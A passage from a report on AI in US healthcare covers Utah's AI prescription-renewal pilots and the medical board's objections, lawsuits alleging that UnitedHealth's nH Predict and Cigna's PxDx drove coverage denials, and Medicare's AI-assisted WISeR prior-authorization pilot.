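When Utah announced the pilot, Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its software matches doctors 99 percent of the time. The claim comes from a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, and both of the company's founders are among the study's authors. The software's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2 percent of visits, but its top diagnosis matched in only 81 percent.

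Urgent care requires a different skill from renewing prescriptions. A patient with a new complaint usually describes the problem, and many minor illnesses get similar treatment whatever the exact diagnosis. Renewing a prescription for a chronic condition depends on whether something has changed, such as kidney function, that the patient may not have noticed. High agreement with doctors also means less when most requests should be approved. If doctors would refuse one renewal in 200, software that approved everything would agree with them 99.5 percent of the time.

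Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarizes the pilot's first five months, all in the first phase. The software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. Counting approval by either physician, agreement was 97 percent. Of the requests that the software declined to renew, physicians thought it was right in 69 percent and overcautious in the rest.

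These results are encouraging, but the apixaban case shows a flaw in them. The physicians judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered, so a missing blood test would mislead both the software and the reviewers. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic. The 97 percent figure is generous because it required approval from only one of two physicians. In about 3 percent of recommended renewals, neither physician was satisfied with the available information, and in the third phase most renewals like those would go straight to the pharmacy.

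Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests after seeing which refusals were too cautious. That would make the software more convenient, but its caution is part of why the early results look safe, and the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, describes that caution as a good sign. Any retuning would need a new round of advance review to show that the software was not also approving more bad renewals.

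*Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status report at about three months, records no serious incidents. Where the software and the supervising clinicians disagreed, Doctronic's own analyses rated the risk as minor-to-moderate at worst. But doctors were approving every renewal before release, so these results are little evidence of how the software would perform alone. The office also had no robust evidence of benefits yet, only anecdotes about multilingual service, round-the-clock access and convenience for some pharmacists.

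The same report mentions a red-team exercise in which outside testers tried to make the system misbehave and found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use. The office concluded that the pilot's guardrails substantially limit the risk to typical users and that hard stops prevent the release of controlled substances. That conclusion is reasonable but incomplete, because ordinary patients can also mislead the software. For example, someone who wants to avoid a doctor's visit can falsely say that his blood tests are up to date.

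The state has since started an independent evaluation of Doctronic's figures, and the 2026 amendments require the office to audit participants regularly.

### The medical board calls for a halt

The state's physician licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In an April 20, 2026 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the AI office suspend the program immediately pending further discussion. The signers argued that each renewal requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without assessment can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

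The directors of the Division and the AI office replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They declined to suspend the pilot because a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal. They said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the AI office could change or cancel the pilot if the software missed its safety benchmarks. They also reminded the board that its role is advisory and added in a footnote that such letters should come out of public meetings. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, told the Associated Press, speaking only for himself, that the message had been "no, you don't have a say in it."

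The two sides were partly arguing about different phases. The directors' answer works for the first phase but mostly doesn't address the second and third, where the board's worry about renewals without assessment applies most strongly. The board, however, described renewals as they should be. In its May memorandum, the state counters that many doctors, telehealth services and pharmacists already renew drugs on limited information. In Utah a pharmacist can dispense a 30-day emergency refill, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. The state accepts that this comparison is imperfect, because a patient's long-term record matters most in chronic illness and a pharmacist may at least know the patient.

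The office rejected a strict requirement for access to patients' health records, which would shut out people with no regular doctor, about 22 percent of Utah adults by one estimate. It recommended instead that Doctronic urge patients, on their first or second visit, to share their records or take a free video appointment, and that it record the reason if they decline. This keeps the service open to people who have the most trouble getting renewals elsewhere, but it also means the software will keep renewing drugs for patients whose records it hasn't seen.

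Public Citizen (2026) backed the board on May 13. The group objected that human review becomes occasional by design as the phases advance, that institutional pressure can make sign-off a formality, and that the evidence came largely from simulations and company-written papers. It also objected to phrases such as "AI doctor," which appears in the title of the Doctronic founders' urgent-care study. It called for documentation of when clinicians override the software and for preserved records of what the software relied on and recommended. The agreement partly meets the first demand, since Doctronic must report how often its physicians disagree with the software. It does much less to help a patient or board investigator who wants the full record of a single case.

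Public Citizen also argued that the AI office should defer to the medical board on medical questions. The state has given the board a larger role but no veto. A joint working group now discusses proposals before approval, and in its slides the state asks the board to help evaluate about 40 new ones. The state also suggests possible longer-term models there, including one that resembles physician licensure, with FDA evaluation, a digital residency and continuing enforcement by the Division.

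### Newer pilots and Doctronic's second year

Utah's later agreements have stricter written terms. Legion Health's software renews maintenance drugs for depression and anxiety, but not antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, and it must hand the patient to a clinician at any sign of suicidality, mania or pregnancy. The Utah Department of Commerce says Legion must reach more than 98 percent agreement with physicians on its first 250 requests, which they review in advance, and more than 99 percent on the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Doctronic's early results of 91 percent, or 97 percent with a second opinion, would not have met the first threshold. The companies' figures may not be strictly comparable, since the companies treat different patients and may count disagreements differently.

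TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes Legion's terms as a partial response to criticism of the Doctronic pilot. A March analysis of that pilot in *JAMA Health Forum* had found meaningful state guardrails, but also limited evidence before launch and unresolved questions of accountability.

In October 2026, Utah approved three more pilots. August AI will handle refills. Expect Fitness will assess patients and provide exercises and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. Nolla Health, which will charge $4.99 a month, will go further than any of the renewal companies by diagnosing acne and writing the first prescription (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

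A first prescription differs legally from a renewal because the software is not continuing an earlier doctor's judgment. Utah has therefore set tighter limits, which its FAQ lists. Nolla may prescribe only creams and gels, such as tretinoin and clindamycin, and only to adults. The program excludes severe cases and patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding. At first, two independent Utah physicians must approve every prescription. Nolla can apply to have prescriptions reviewed weekly, after they are issued, once physicians have agreed with the software at least 95 percent of the time and it has missed no mandatory stops over hundreds of cases. Later, physicians will check at least 10 percent of prescriptions each month.

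Nolla's agreement threshold is lower than Legion's, even though its task is harder. This is probably because its drugs are mild, and a wrong acne cream does less damage than a wrong antidepressant. Unlike Doctronic under its original agreement, Nolla must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and its software then goes back to full physician review.

Doctronic's first term ended in late October 2026. The signed agreement allowed one extension of up to 12 months, and the 2026 amendments raised the limit to two extensions, so the pilot could last up to three years. It is unclear whether the state granted an extension. The FAQ covers the October pilots but still gives Doctronic's original dates and describes any continuation as the office's decision. Without an extension, the Division's promise has lapsed, and Doctronic would risk enforcement for any further AI renewals.

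The pilot's current phase is also uncertain. It was still in the first phase after about seven months, and in July the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. Under the per-group rule, some groups of drugs could now be in the second phase while others wait.

None of this binds the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the agreement makes Doctronic responsible for any federal permission it needs. Public Citizen, citing legal scholars, contends that software that prescribes on its own is probably a medical device, which would bring it under the FDA. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has so far signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The agency can reverse that enforcement choice, which doesn't settle whether the software needs authorization. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought authorization.

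## Lawsuits over insurers' use of algorithms to deny care

Health insurers did not need new permission to use software in deciding whether to pay for treatment, unlike the companies named in Utah's agreements, which needed permission for their software to renew prescriptions. Doctors still sign the refusals, but patients have sued several insurers, alleging that the software actually makes the decisions. The main case is *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, in federal court in Minnesota.

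The case concerns Medicare Advantage. Medicare is the federal health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, and under Medicare Advantage it pays private insurers to provide its benefits. About 33 million people had such plans in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Almost all of them need prior authorization for some services, meaning the insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay. Stays in skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after leaving the hospital, are among the services that most often require it. Insurers also review these stays while they are under way, so a patient can lose coverage during her recovery.

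### A forecast of when the patient should go home

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fell at home in Wisconsin in May 2022 and broke his leg and ankle. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), he spent a month in a nursing facility without physical activity, then began physical therapy. UnitedHealthcare, the insurance arm of UnitedHealth Group, paid for his care from July 1 to July 20, then stopped because it considered more days there "not medically necessary." His therapist's notes recorded weakness and reduced movement. The family appealed without success and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month, about $150,000 in total, until he died in July 2023.

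The plaintiffs blame a program called nH Predict. Its developer, naviHealth, manages care after hospital stays for several insurers, and UnitedHealth bought the company in 2020. The program compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients to estimate how long she will need care and when she should be discharged.

The plaintiffs allege that naviHealth turned forecasts of this kind into coverage decisions. They say that employees had to keep nursing stays within 1 percent of the projected number of days and that the company disciplined or fired those who did not. On a 20-day forecast, 1 percent is less than five hours, so any such target presumably applied to an employee's average across many patients. The allegation comes from an investigation by the health news outlet STAT.

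The plaintiffs also allege that winning an appeal achieved little. Glennette Kell could not walk after injuring her knee. An independent reviewer restored her coverage on September 27, 2023, but UnitedHealthcare had sent her a second denial the day before. Kell says that after each denial she asked which doctor had decided she no longer needed care, and that the company refused to tell her.

### What UnitedHealth says about who decides

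UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides anything. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, follows each patient and may approve more days but may not refuse them. A coordinator who cannot establish that the care is medically necessary refers the case to a medical director, a licensed physician who reviews the patient's records against Medicare's criteria. Only the medical director can refuse payment, and the company says medical directors do not rely on nH Predict when they do so. naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors.

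By this account, nH Predict is a planning tool. Coordinators use it to arrange home care or safety equipment before a patient leaves the facility, and to help choose when to next review whether she still needs to be there.

Using the forecast to schedule reviews matters more than the company suggests. A medical director can end a patient's coverage only after a coordinator sends him the case. A 14-day forecast may prompt a review in the second week, while a 40-day forecast may mean no review for a month. So the software could shorten stays even if every refusal came from a physician who had never seen the forecast. UnitedHealth responds that coordinators use their own clinical judgment to schedule reviews.

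In February 2025 the court noted that UnitedHealth denied any use of nH Predict. A year later the company described in some detail how it used the tool. The earlier denial may have referred only to coverage decisions.

### The "90 percent error rate"

The plaintiffs open their complaint by claiming that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate, and news reports have repeated the figure ever since. The plaintiffs base it on an allegation that internal appeals and federal administrative law judges reverse more than 90 percent of denials. They plead this "upon information and belief," meaning that they believe it but don't yet claim to have proof. The figure can only describe denials that patients appealed, as BenefitsPRO (2023) made clear when the case began, though it mentioned only the appeals to judges.

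The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. At those rates, if UnitedHealthcare denied 1,000 claims, patients would appeal about 2 of them and would nearly always win, and nobody would reexamine the other 998. The appeals can't show whether most denials are wrong or almost none are.

The 0.2 percent figure is also the wrong one for this case because it comes from a KFF study of plans sold to individuals on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, where appeals are much rarer. In Medicare Advantage in 2024, according to KFF, patients appealed 11.5 percent of prior authorization denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the denials they appealed.

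| | Rates alleged in the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* | Medicare Advantage in 2024, from KFF |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Appealed | 2 | 115 |
| Reversed | about 2 | 93 |
| Never appealed | 998 | 885 |

The Medicare Advantage figures imply that insurers would have reversed at least 9 percent of all denials on appeal. The share they should have reversed is probably between 9 and 81 percent. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but a patient recovering from a stroke may not appeal even with a strong case. If unappealed denials were wrong half as often as appealed ones, about 45 percent of all denials would be wrong. KFF adds that a reversal sometimes means only that the first request lacked the right paperwork. The reversal rate may also be falling. Becker's *Where prior authorization stands* reports that Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67 percent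 of appealed denials in 2025, though those figures come from a newer reporting system and may not be comparable.

These numbers cover all kinds of prior authorization at all Medicare Advantage insurers, whether or not an algorithm was involved, so they don't measure nH Predict's error rate. Calculating that rate would require comparing the program's forecasts with the days of care patients turned out to need, which appeals data don't contain.

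The plaintiffs' own histories also fit poorly with the claim that appeals nearly always succeed. Most of the appeals that the complaint describes for its first five patients failed, partly because people who win quickly have less reason to sue. But in several of these cases, an independent reviewer agreed with the insurer.

### Why the court excused the unfinished appeals

UnitedHealth asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs had skipped required appeals and that federal law preempts their claims. These two arguments often defeat suits against Medicare Advantage insurers. *The Caris MPI Decision*, an article by the law firm AGG, says courts usually dismiss claims by out-of-network medical providers on these grounds.

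The first of these arguments rests on exhaustion, the rule that anyone with a claim arising under the Medicare Act must normally finish the program's own appeals before going to court. A patient in a nursing facility appeals to an independent reviewer, asks the same reviewer to reconsider, then appeals to an administrative law judge and finally to the Medicare Appeals Council. None of the plaintiffs had finished this process. They argued that they didn't need to because they were challenging how UnitedHealth made decisions, not any particular denial.

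Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota rejected that argument in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* of February 13, 2025. He reasoned that the exhaustion rule applied because all the claims arose from refused benefits.

He then excused the plaintiffs from following it. Courts can waive the last part of the exhaustion rule after considering whether the lawsuit is separate from the claim for benefits, whether delay would cause irreparable harm, and whether further appeals would be futile. Tunheim found that the suit was not separate, but that irreparable harm and futility were enough to justify a waiver. Patients who lose coverage in the middle of their recovery must pay for care themselves or go without it, and those who go without may fall at home or die before any refund arrives.

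His reasoning on futility depended on allegations that UnitedHealthcare issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal and paid the few claims that got close to the final stage. Paying a claim ends the appeal, so the patient never gets the final decision she needs to sue. If the allegation about payments is true, an insurer could keep its methods out of court by paying the few patients who persist.

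At this stage the judge had to treat the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, so he did not find that UnitedHealth had done any of this. UnitedHealth Group denies both practices in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) and still lists exhaustion among its defenses.

### Why only the contract claims survived

The second argument, preemption, eliminated five of the plaintiffs' seven claims. The Medicare Act provides that federal standards for Medicare Advantage plans "shall supersede any State law or regulation," except for state licensing laws and laws on insurers' solvency. Under the test Tunheim applied, a state-law claim fails if it regulates the same subject as a federal Medicare standard or frustrates that standard's purpose. He held that preemption covers judge-made law, such as the law of bad faith, as well as statutes.

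The claims failed for related reasons:

- For unjust enrichment, the court would have had to decide which services the insurer owed its members, and Medicare's rules already define those.
- For insurance bad faith, it would have had to decide whether the denials, and the use of nH Predict to make them, were reasonable. Federal rules govern how plans make coverage decisions.
- The claims under Oregon, Minnesota and California statutes relied on state requirements for reasonable handling of insurance claims, which cover the same ground.

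The plaintiffs argued that state law could supplement the federal rules. An appeals court had permitted this where a federal standard was very general, but Tunheim found the standards in this case more specific. They already require an insurer to consider the patient's medical history, her physician's recommendations and clinical notes.

The two surviving claims are breach of contract and breach of the implied duty to perform a contract in good faith. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents told members that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" on their care, with no mention of AI. Tunheim concluded that he could compare what the company did with what it promised without applying Medicare's standards. In June 2025, after UnitedHealth asked him to reconsider, he kept both claims but limited them to breaches of the plan documents.

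A court may consider whether the insurer broke a promise in its member booklet, but it may not consider whether it is reasonable to let an algorithm end a patient's nursing care. An insurer could remove that promise from next year's booklet, although some laws now require a doctor to make the denial regardless of what the plan documents say.

The promise may also be fairly easy to keep. "Clinical services staff" probably includes nurses and physical therapists, so UnitedHealth could argue that it kept the promise even if coordinators effectively decided when patients went home. The plaintiffs need to show that the software took over the decision from the staff as well as from the physicians. That question would be hard to settle if staff formally made the decisions but nearly always followed the forecast, because the plan documents don't define what it means to "make" a decision.

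### What UnitedHealth has to hand over

UnitedHealth wanted to limit the first round of evidence to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases, and then to ask for judgment. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused. On March 9, 2026, in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), she ordered the company to produce a good deal more, including:

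- documents that discuss or analyze nH Predict, and records of who developed it, why, and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions
- policies and training materials for nursing facility claims since January 2017, two and a half years before UnitedHealth began using the program
- documents about the purchase of naviHealth that concern post-acute care claims or the savings it expected on them
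- records of the performance evaluations, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on post-acute care
- documents from UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board about its oversight of nH Predict
- records of government investigations into the use of nH Predict or other AI tools on these claims
- the names and contact details of the staff involved in ending coverage for 300 members of the proposed class.

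Records of pay and discipline could be the most decisive evidence in the dispute. If coordinators lost bonuses or jobs for exceeding the forecast, it would be hard to describe nH Predict as a planning tool. Without such a pattern, the plaintiffs' main theory would look much weaker.

The order also mentions a 2024 Senate report, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase suggests the software may have contributed, but naviHealth also brought its own reviewers and procedures, and closer review by people could raise the denial rate without any algorithm.

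Elkins did not require UnitedHealth to produce the data, rules, source code or medical guidelines behind nH Predict, because she was not persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims. This follows from the February 2025 ruling, because the accuracy of the forecasts doesn't matter if the only question is whether clinicians made the decisions. The plaintiffs will probably learn how naviHealth's staff used the program, but the case may never establish the program's real error rate.

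The order gave UnitedHealth 21 days to comply. The judge later extended the deadline to April 29, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*.

### A class action and the filed-rate defense

The plaintiffs want to sue on behalf of everyone who lost benefits because of nH Predict since November 14, 2019. To do so, they need the judge to certify the class, which means finding that one case can fairly resolve the whole group's claims. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave them until December 31, 2026, to move for certification and gave UnitedHealth until March 4, 2027, to oppose the motion. The case is due to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. These dates may have changed, because in September Elkins gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and asked both sides to propose changes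 to the rest of the schedule.

Class certification will be difficult if nobody recorded how nH Predict affected each denial. In March 2026, another judge of the same court refused to certify a class of patients who said that a UnitedHealth unit had not fully covered HIV prevention. Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit Defeats Class Bid Over HIV Prevention Coverage* (2026) reports that the patients' expert tried to infer class membership from claims data, and that the judge found this method not rigorous enough. The *Lokken* plaintiffs may have to draw similar inferences to separate patients whose coverage ended because of nH Predict's forecast from those whose coverage would have ended anyway.

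Damages raise a related problem. A court could compensate patients for what the breach cost them individually, such as the roughly $10,000 that Kell paid for her own care. UnitedHealth would argue that Kell lost nothing if a conscientious doctor would also have denied coverage. To decide this, the court would probably have to apply Medicare's coverage rules to her medical records, which is close to the inquiry that preemption forbids.

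The plaintiffs' other argument is that members overpaid for their plans because the claims process was worse than UnitedHealthcare had promised. Kell's premium was $130 a month. If an expert concluded that the plan was worth 10 percent less than promised, she would be owed $13 a month, or $156 a year. This is far less than $10,000, but the same method would work for every member, and none would have to prove that they needed more nursing care.

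UnitedHealth's newest defense targets this second option. The filed-rate doctrine, which courts developed for railroads and other regulated industries, bars damages that would in effect change a price a company has filed with its regulator. Courts reason that regulators should decide whether such prices are fair, and that customers who sue should not pay less than others for the same service. Medicare Advantage premiums rest on bids that insurers file with the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. UnitedHealth can therefore argue that a 10 percent refund would in effect let a jury lower the premium.

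In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the plaintiffs objected that the defense came more than a year after the deadline for changes, although UnitedHealth had known their theory of damages since at least 2024. They also cited an earlier case in the same court, in which the doctrine did not bar claims over a practice the company had not disclosed to the regulator. If the court follows that case, it may matter whether UnitedHealth told CMS about nH Predict.

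Elkins allowed the new defense on September 1, 2026, after a hearing, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). UnitedHealth added it to its answer three days later. Elkins's ruling doesn't decide whether the defense applies. If it does, the plaintiffs will have to rely on individual losses, which are larger but much harder to prove for a whole class.

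### Humana and Cigna

Humana, the second-largest Medicare Advantage insurer, faces a similar suit in Kentucky over its use of nH Predict. The plaintiffs' *Class Action Complaint* (2024) challenges the process rather than any individual denial. Humana also raised exhaustion and preemption. Its *Defendant's Response to Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025) urged the judge not to follow *Lokken*. Its strongest argument was that the appeals court covering Kentucky lets plaintiffs sue before finishing their administrative appeals only if the lawsuit is entirely separate from the claim for benefits. Tunheim had found that the Minnesota suit was not entirely separate.

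In August 2025, the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* granted Humana's motion to dismiss in part and denied it in part. The two sides have since been exchanging documents, and the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) records their joint request for another 16 weeks. The plaintiffs have not yet sought class certification. Two federal courts have now allowed claims about nH Predict to go forward, but neither has decided whether an insurer let the program replace its clinicians.

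The Cigna case involves much simpler software. PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis," checks whether the diagnosis on a claim appears on Cigna's list of accepted reasons for a test or treatment. If it doesn't, the system sets the claim aside for denial, and a doctor can sign a batch of such denials at once. The investigative news organization ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that PxDx speeds up payment for routine claims and does not deny anyone care, because the reviews take place after treatment.

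Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their lawyers at the Clarkson Law Firm brought the UnitedHealth case a few months later, according to The Hospitalist. Many of the patients had coverage through an employer, so the federal law on employee benefits applied instead of the Medicare Act. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case continue. As in *Lokken*, the plan's wording was important. It assigned medical necessity decisions to a medical director, and the judge doubted that signing off on PxDx's output could meet that requirement.

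The Cigna case is easier to understand than the one against UnitedHealth because nobody can review a medical record in 1.2 seconds. The signature therefore can't represent a doctor's individual judgment. Most of the denials may still have been correct, because a mismatch between a test and a diagnosis is sometimes an obvious reason not to pay. UnitedHealth's medical directors may spend much longer on each case. The plaintiffs there have to prove that the forecast has a subtler influence, affecting when a patient's case reaches a doctor and what outcome staff expect.

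### Who answers for a wrong denial

The insurer holds the role in law. It has separate contracts with Medicare and the patient, and nH Predict has no legal standing in either. Within the company, the plan documents assign coverage decisions to clinicians, and UnitedHealth says that only physicians refuse payment.

Those physicians can lose their licenses, as can the nurses and therapists who work as coordinators. But states have disagreed over whether deciding on coverage is the practice of medicine, so a medical board may not be able to act against a physician who signs denials carelessly. A patient also needs to know whom to report, and Kell says she could not get a name. The state can in principle act against the insurer's license, because the Medicare Act leaves state licensing laws in place. Doing so over a disputed nursing stay would be drastic, since it would affect every other member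 of the plan.

Under the Minnesota ruling, a patient who sues the insurer under state law must prove that it broke its promise about who makes coverage decisions, not just that the denial was unreasonable. A malpractice claim against the medical director would be difficult, because he never treated her and may have owed her no duty as a doctor. naviHealth is also a defendant, but UnitedHealth owns it, so the same corporate group would pay either way.

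For now, patients pay when an insurer denies coverage. Darlene Buckner, another plaintiff, says she owes about $67,000 for care after heart surgery, and others went home because they couldn't afford to stay. The plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth gains because it keeps their premiums and Medicare's payments without paying for the promised care. They also allege that the company directs some patients to traditional Medicare after denying them coverage, which would pass the cost to taxpayers.

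Patients have the least access to records. The plaintiffs allege that when patients or their doctors asked for an nH Predict report, employees refused because the information was proprietary. UnitedHealth denies this. The order requiring the company to produce its internal documents about the program came 28 months after the lawsuit was filed. A patient who appeals through Medicare without suing can't use that order. The reviewer can restore her coverage but can't stop the insurer from using the program on other patients.

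## Medicare's AI review pilot and the laws that reserve denials to doctors

Traditional Medicare, the part of the program that the government runs itself, has rarely made doctors ask permission before treating a patient. In January 2026, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, began a pilot in six states that has technology companies review requests for 13 kinds of treatment with the help of AI. The pilot is called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR. The patients suing UnitedHealth could rely on their plan documents, but a patient in WISeR has no contract with the company that denies her request.

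In support of the pilot, CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) cites an estimate that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on services of little value in 2022. It also describes an earlier prior authorization program for certain outpatient procedures, which helped cut Medicare's spending on five of them from $51 million to $35 million per half-year over four years.

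### How a request moves through WISeR

Suppose a doctor in Ohio plans a spinal steroid injection for a patient's back pain. She can send the patient's records to the company that reviews requests from Ohio, which compares them with Medicare's existing coverage policies. If the records satisfy the policies, the company's software can approve the request alone. Before the company refuses a request, a "human clinician with relevant clinical expertise" must review the case. The rule doesn't require that clinician to be a physician.

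After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes and can ask to discuss it with another clinician. She can also skip the request, treat the patient and send Medicare the bill, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, a company should normally decide within three days, or two if waiting could seriously endanger the patient.

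The other treatments include implanted nerve stimulators, fusion of the neck vertebrae, knee arthroscopy for arthritis and, in some states, skin substitutes for wounds. CMS left out emergency care. The Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) lists the companies: Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona. In April, CMS postponed the reviews for two of the treatments, deep brain stimulation and a type of spinal decompression.

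### Payment for refusals

A company earns nothing for approving a request. When a request ends without a paid claim, CMS credits the company with the average amount that Medicare recently paid for the treatment in that region. It subtracts a percentage for denials that Medicare's ordinary contractors would have made anyway, then pays the company a share of what remains. In April 2026, the Council for Citizens Against Government Waste, a lobbying group that opposes WISeR, put that share at 10 to 20 percent (CCAGW, 2026).

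If a treatment costs Medicare $5,000 on average and the ordinary contractors used to deny 3 percent of claims for it, the company is credited with saving $4,850 per denial. At a 15 percent share, it earns $727.50 for each one.

CMS argues that the payment rules discourage wrong refusals. It pays the company only once for repeated refusals of the same request within 120 days, and it takes the money back if the claim later succeeds on appeal. The company also bears the cost of every resubmission. But these safeguards work only if somebody contests the refusal, because otherwise the company keeps its fee whether or not the refusal was correct.

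CMS can audit even cases that nobody contested and lower the company's quality score. The digital-rights group EFF (2026), which sued CMS for records about the pilot, found that a low score reduces payments by only 5 to 10 percent. A company that wrongly refused enough patients to raise its fees by 20 percent would still earn about 8 percent more after the largest cut. CMS can also withhold payments altogether or remove a company from the pilot, which are probably stronger deterrents.

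### The first months

The public figures on denials are incomplete. According to EFF, two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. The Medicare Policy Initiative reports that in Texas about 62 percent of requests were approved at first and 84 percent after a physician's review. Approval rates in Medicare Advantage often exceed 90 percent, although the mix of treatments differs.

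In the Texas figures, physicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that failed at first. The safeguard worked as CMS intended if they did so before the company answered the doctor, but if the doctor had already received a refusal, physicians overturned more than half of the first refusals. Democrats on the Senate Finance Committee suspect something like the second case. Their background paper, *Resolution to Provide for Congressional Disapproval of CMMI WISeR Model* (Senate Finance Committee, 2026), contends that companies often meet the deadline by issuing a denial, which forces the doctor to start again.

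The evidence of delay is stronger. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some of them 23 days old. Zyter had sent no decision letters, and Virtix had sent blank or incomplete ones. One request in EFF's records went unanswered for 83 days. Washington hospitals said in a hospital association survey, published by Senator Cantwell's office (2026), that procedures once approved in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks.

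Some of these problems are typical of a rushed launch, as the companies told CMS. Innovaccer warned a month beforehand that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software was ready. Hanson also points out that the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care, but delays burden patients too. Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that Bill Curry, an Oklahoma rancher with back pain, spent 10 hours on the road for a single injection this year because he learned only during his first trip that he needed approval.

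### Who answers for a wrong refusal

Each refusal involves four parties. The company decides, a clinician reviews, a Medicare administrative contractor (a private firm that processes claims) formally denies the claim, and CMS runs the program. In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" from the claims contractors to the companies, because the contractors must follow the companies' findings.

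If a company wrongly refuses to approve a procedure to stabilize a woman's fractured vertebra, she can't appeal unless she has the procedure anyway, because Medicare's appeals start from a denied claim and a refusal in advance isn't one. Her doctor must first warn her in writing that Medicare will probably not pay. Once Medicare denies the claim, she can appeal through the same stages as anyone else in traditional Medicare, ending in federal court. Patients who can't afford to risk the bill can only ask their doctors to resubmit the request.

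If the appeal fails, the patient owes the money unless the doctor forgot to give the warning, in which case the doctor or hospital usually bears the loss. Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, told Bloomberg Government (*Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics*) that he expects doctors to be "on the hook" and that some will stop providing the care.

A successful appeal gets the treatment paid for. It doesn't compensate the woman for two months of pain or for a second fracture while she waited. To recover damages for those, she would have to sue somebody, and each possible defendant has a good defense:

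- The federal government can be sued only where it has consented, and the Medicare Act sends disputes about benefits into the appeals process. The statute behind Medicare's pilots also bars courts from reviewing their design.
- The company can say that it was doing the government's work. Courts have generally protected Medicare's claims contractors on that basis, though it is uncertain how far the protection would extend to a company that earns a share of the savings.
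- The reviewing clinician, like an insurer's medical director, never treated her and may be out of a medical board's reach.

Her own doctor is easier to sue than any of them. In *Wickline v. State of California* (1986), a patient lost her leg after a public insurer approved a shorter hospital stay than her surgeon had requested. The appeals court said that a physician who accepts a payer's limit without protest remains responsible for the patient. It did not hold the insurer liable, but said a payer could be liable for defects in its cost-control process. So a doctor in a WISeR state who accepts a bad refusal too easily may face a malpractice claim over a decision someone else made.

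Records are also hard to get. Under the design document, doctors receive the decision on each request and no other data about the pilot. When Think Global Health asked Cohere about its numbers for *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, the company referred the question to CMS. House Democrats asked CMS for the rates of refusals, appeals and reversals in a June letter released by Representative DelBene's office (2026). Most of the publicly available detail came from EFF's lawsuit.

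### Congress and the pilot

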